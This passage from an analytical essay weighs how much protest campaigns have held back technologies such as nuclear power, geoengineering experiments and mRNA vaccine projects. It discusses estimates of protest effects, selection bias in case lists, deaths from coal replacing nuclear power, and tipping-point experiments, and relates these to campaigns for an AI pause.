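| President Reagan's turn towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, another geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties that followed Reagan's change | 5–15 |
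| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

The measure understates campaigners' role if it is read as their share of the credit. Suppose the halt on GM crops had a 60% chance of happening with the protests and a 20% chance without them. The effect is 40 percentage points. If history ran 100 times with the protests, the halt would happen 60 times, and 20 of those halts would have happened anyway. The protests would have made the difference in the other 40, so campaigners could claim two-thirds of the credit for the halt.

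Harrison rates protest as less influential on international agreements than on the national decisions that came before them. This is plausible, since a treaty also needs other governments to agree. The finding is discouraging for campaigners who want a global pause on AI.

These ranges, which Harrison calls confidence intervals, are personal judgements made after two to five hours of research on each case, so they are less precise than they look. Some rest on better evidence than others. Harvard's advisory committee put SCoPEx on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council demanded its cancellation. It is harder to tell what critics of SPICE achieved, because the lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent.

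### The campaigns that nobody lists

None of these collections can show how often dissenters succeed, because their compilers looked for technologies that people had held back. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* found its cases by brainstorming, asking others and searching related writing. Harrison wanted cases that resembled AI and involved protest. He set aside the American supersonic airliner partly because its cost and technical problems may have mattered more than its opponents did. Leaving out such cases makes protest look more effective.

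Maas's list of 160 cases doesn't show how often campaigns succeed, because it leaves out the campaigns that failed. Campaigners did not cause all 160 cases, but even if they had, their success rate would be 80% if 40 other campaigns had failed and 1% if 15,840 had.

Failed campaigns are easy to forget because the technologies they opposed now seem ordinary. Around 1930 the American musicians' union spent more than $500,000 on advertisements against recorded music in cinemas. In the 1970s prominent ethicists opposed in vitro fertilisation, which has since produced more than ten million babies. A list of technologies that people successfully resisted would include neither recorded cinema music nor in vitro fertilisation.

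Maas argues that lists of abandoned technologies are too short, because quietly dropped projects leave few records. He is probably right, but most of the missing projects would have died without any campaign. Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues note in *Technologies in Decline* that scholars have mostly studied how new technologies emerge, and have only fairly recently begun to ask how they decline. Historians have therefore worked through few records of decline.

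Because failed campaigns are missing, it is also hard to learn which tactics work. Harrison observes that successful campaigns often brought together many kinds of groups and benefited from an alarming event. To tell whether a broad coalition helps, we would need to know how often failed campaigns had one too. If nine out of ten successful campaigns and nine out of ten failed ones had a broad coalition, it would not explain why some succeeded.

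A better study would select campaigns without regard to how they ended. A researcher could take an old directory of American associations, pick out every group that opposed a technology, and find out what happened over the next thirty years. This would be slow and would still miss groups too small for the directory. The existing collections of cases show that restraint is possible but give little idea of how likely it is.

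### Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power appears in both AI Impacts' and Harrison's collections, and in its American history the effect of critics is hard to separate from other causes. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A single joint committee of Congress oversaw the AEC, and few outsiders took part in its decisions.

Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, studied how such arrangements break down. They followed eight issues through decades of magazine and newspaper coverage, congressional records, directories of interest groups, regulatory data and stock prices. They argue that most issues have both a favourable and an unfavourable image, but that public attention tends to settle on one at a time. The dominant image of nuclear power, for example, changed from electricity "too cheap to meter"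 in 1955 to danger two decades later.

A technology's worsening image encourages other institutions to get involved, and each one gives critics another place to win. Baumgartner and Jones call the result "subsystem collapse", which they define in a passage reprinted in *Subsystem collapse* as a change that lets interests unfriendly to an industry take part in decisions about it. *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems* describes a subsystem as a small network of government agencies, members of Congress and interest groups that effectively controls a policy.

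The critics began in the AEC's licensing hearings. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) explains that citizen groups feared a catastrophic accident but could not find a respectable technical basis for that fear, so they argued instead about the small amounts of radioactivity that reactors release in normal operation. From 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two experts from the AEC's own Livermore laboratory, supported them. In 1971 the AEC gave way and proposed much stricter limits on these releases.

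The same year, a federal court ordered the AEC to take environmental effects seriously when it licensed reactors. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the AEC and give regulation to a separate agency, and in 1977 it dissolved the joint committee. In 1976 California forbade new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste.

Critics of nuclear power changed press coverage and official procedures well before they had most voters on their side. In June 1976 Californians rejected an anti-nuclear ballot measure by about two to one, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. Baumgartner and Jones therefore overstate the shift in opinion when they write that Americans in the mid-1970s were as firmly convinced of the dangers of nuclear power as they had once been of its promise.

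### Critics, costs and falling demand

Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Many people date the nuclear industry's decline to that accident. Construction costs were already rising rapidly before it, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, according to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. Utilities placed their last order of that era in 1978.

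Slower growth in demand for electricity was probably a large part of the reason. Demand had grown by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973, but grew by only 2–3% a year over the next decade. A utility that expected 7% growth would plan for demand to nearly double in ten years, whereas at 2.5% it would rise by only 28%. Utilities had therefore ordered far more plants than they needed, and they cancelled many coal plants as well.

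Critics helped to raise costs, so high costs are not a completely separate explanation. If a company borrows the full price of a plant at 10% interest and a legal challenge delays construction by two years, the debt grows by 21%. AI Impacts blames safety oversight for a tenfold rise in American construction costs, though some of that rise must have come from wages and bad management. It adds that plants got cheaper with experience until about 1970. When utilities built fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn, and costs stayed high. This is the opposite of Arthur's model, in which each new adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next.

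France's state-owned utility ordered dozens of nuclear reactors after 1973 and finished them despite large protests. Opponents had few courts, state governments or licensing hearings they could use to delay construction, and the government badly wanted to replace imported oil. The contrast with the United States suggests that American critics owed much of their influence to the number of places where they could object. It also suggests that a determined government can keep building after demand slows.

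Without the critics, American utilities would still have cancelled a large share of their reactors in the 1970s, but they might have finished more of the rest and started ordering again when demand recovered. Robert Scherer, the chairman of Georgia Power, said in Time's *Pulling the Nuclear Plug* that no executive would order a plant "unless he wanted to be certified or committed". Georgia Power later ordered two reactors, which opened in 2023 and 2024 at more than twice the expected cost.

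The campaign also changed the plants that utilities did build. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the people who fought plants such as Diablo Canyon in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire. To be credible, they had to learn each plant's faults and the relevant law.

### Deaths from the coal burned instead

Coal smoke kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, while nuclear power caused less than one. A large reactor produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal causes roughly 170 more deaths a year. At that rate, AI Impacts' range of 1,000 to 10,000 lives corresponds to coal plants running in place of 6 to 60 reactors.

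How many of these deaths to attribute to the dissenters depends on what would have happened without them. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors. If opponents were responsible for ten of those cancellations and coal supplied the missing power, their success led to about 1,700 deaths a year, but it led to none if all the reactors would have been cancelled anyway because of their cost. Gas or lower consumption might also have replaced some of the power, with far fewer deaths than coal.

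The link between the decision and the coal is more direct in Germany, because the government shut working reactors. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the closures led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of the nuclear exit by 10–30 percentage points. Multiplying the two estimates gives an expected 110 to 330 deaths a year from the protests.

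Peter Lang's 2017 global estimate is far higher. He calculated that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths if costs had kept falling and construction had kept accelerating as they did in the 1960s. Few technologies keep up their early growth for fifty years, so his figure is better read as an upper limit. Opponents would add that death rates from past operation don't include the risks of a future accident, long-lived waste and the spread of nuclear weapons.

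### Can a committed quarter overturn a norm?

Campaigners sometimes hear that 25% of a population is enough to change what everyone does. The figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which reports an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30.

In each round, the software paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Both people typed a name for it without consulting each other. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began using a different name and kept using it whatever the others did.

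| Confederates as a share of the group | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% (the largest was 21%) | 5 | On average, 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end |
| 25% to 31% | 5 | Between 72% and 100% of the other members adopted it |

In one pair of groups, the group with one extra confederate succeeded and the other failed. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) describes a model that helps explain the difference. Each player remembers the last 12 names they heard and uses the most common one. If 20% of the people they meet use the new name, the chance of hearing it at least 7 times out of 12 is about 0.4%. At 25%, the chance is about 1.4%. Anyone who switches then repeats the new name to others, which makes them more likely to switch too. Below the tipping point, people who switch tend to switch back before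 they win over anyone else.

The 25% tipping point depends on the details of the game. In the model, it falls to a little over 10% if players remember only the last 4 names and rises to about 40% if they remember 100. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be universal. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates from other research ranging from 3.5% to 40%.

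The players also had no reason to prefer one name to the other. If players earned r times as much for matching on the old name as on the new one, a player would switch only after hearing the new name in more than r ÷ (1 + r) of recent rounds. That threshold is half when players earn the same for either name, two-thirds when they earn twice as much for the old name, and 91% when they earn ten times as much. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found a similar effect when language models played the game. Overturning a name that the models were inclined to choose anyway took a larger minority.

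In another experiment, the material incentives gradually shifted against an established norm. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, used a model that correctly predicted, for 96% of groups, whether the norm would change. In simulations reported in VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, change was almost certain if it needed less than 35% of the group to go first, and very unlikely if it needed more. When the experiment's participants themselves chose the penalty for breaking the norm, they set it so high that a harmful norm survived.

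A more basic difference is that the players in all these games earned money only by doing what others did, while an oil company earns money by selling oil, even if a quarter of its neighbours disapprove. The company also has factories to pay for and can hire lobbyists. A naming game is a better model of a small profession whose members care about each other's opinion, such as the biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974. In such a profession, 25% might be a few dozen people, but 25% of American adults is more than 60 million, which is not a small group.

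### The cancelled mRNA vaccine projects

One committed person can change the course of a technology if that person controls the money. On 5 August 2025 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced the end of 22 federal projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines carry instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Four in five Americans had taken at least one dose of a covid vaccine, and most of those doses used mRNA.

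Kennedy had led Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against many vaccines, and in 2021 he had petitioned regulators to withdraw the covid vaccines. He justified the cancellations by saying that mRNA vaccines failed to protect effectively against infections such as covid and flu. Most infectious disease specialists rejected this reasoning. Protection against catching covid fades within months, but protection against dying of it lasts longer. Manufacturers can also redesign an mRNA vaccine for a new virus much faster than they can most other kinds, which matters in a pandemic. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that covid vaccines of all types prevented at least 14.4 million deaths in their first year. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated a much lower but still very large benefit, about 2.5 million deaths prevented over four years.

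AI Impacts found that officials and the public tend to defer to what they take to be the scientific view. Kennedy's decision shows that a group can succeed without scientific support if it has a political ally. He ended his presidential campaign in August 2024 and endorsed Donald Trump, who later gave him the job. Kennedy's followers were a small share of voters, but their votes were valuable in a close election.

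A different health secretary would probably have kept most of the projects. Trump's first administration had spent billions of dollars on mRNA vaccines in 2020, so the president had no long-standing objection to them. The secretary's effect is therefore unusually clear, at least on the decision to cancel the projects.

The effect on the technology is less clear. The government let some late-stage mRNA contracts continue, and companies could look for private or foreign money. But few private investors will pay for a vaccine against a pandemic that may never come, so federal funding is hard to replace. A later health secretary could start new projects, although companies may hesitate to rely on a government that cancelled 22 projects at once.
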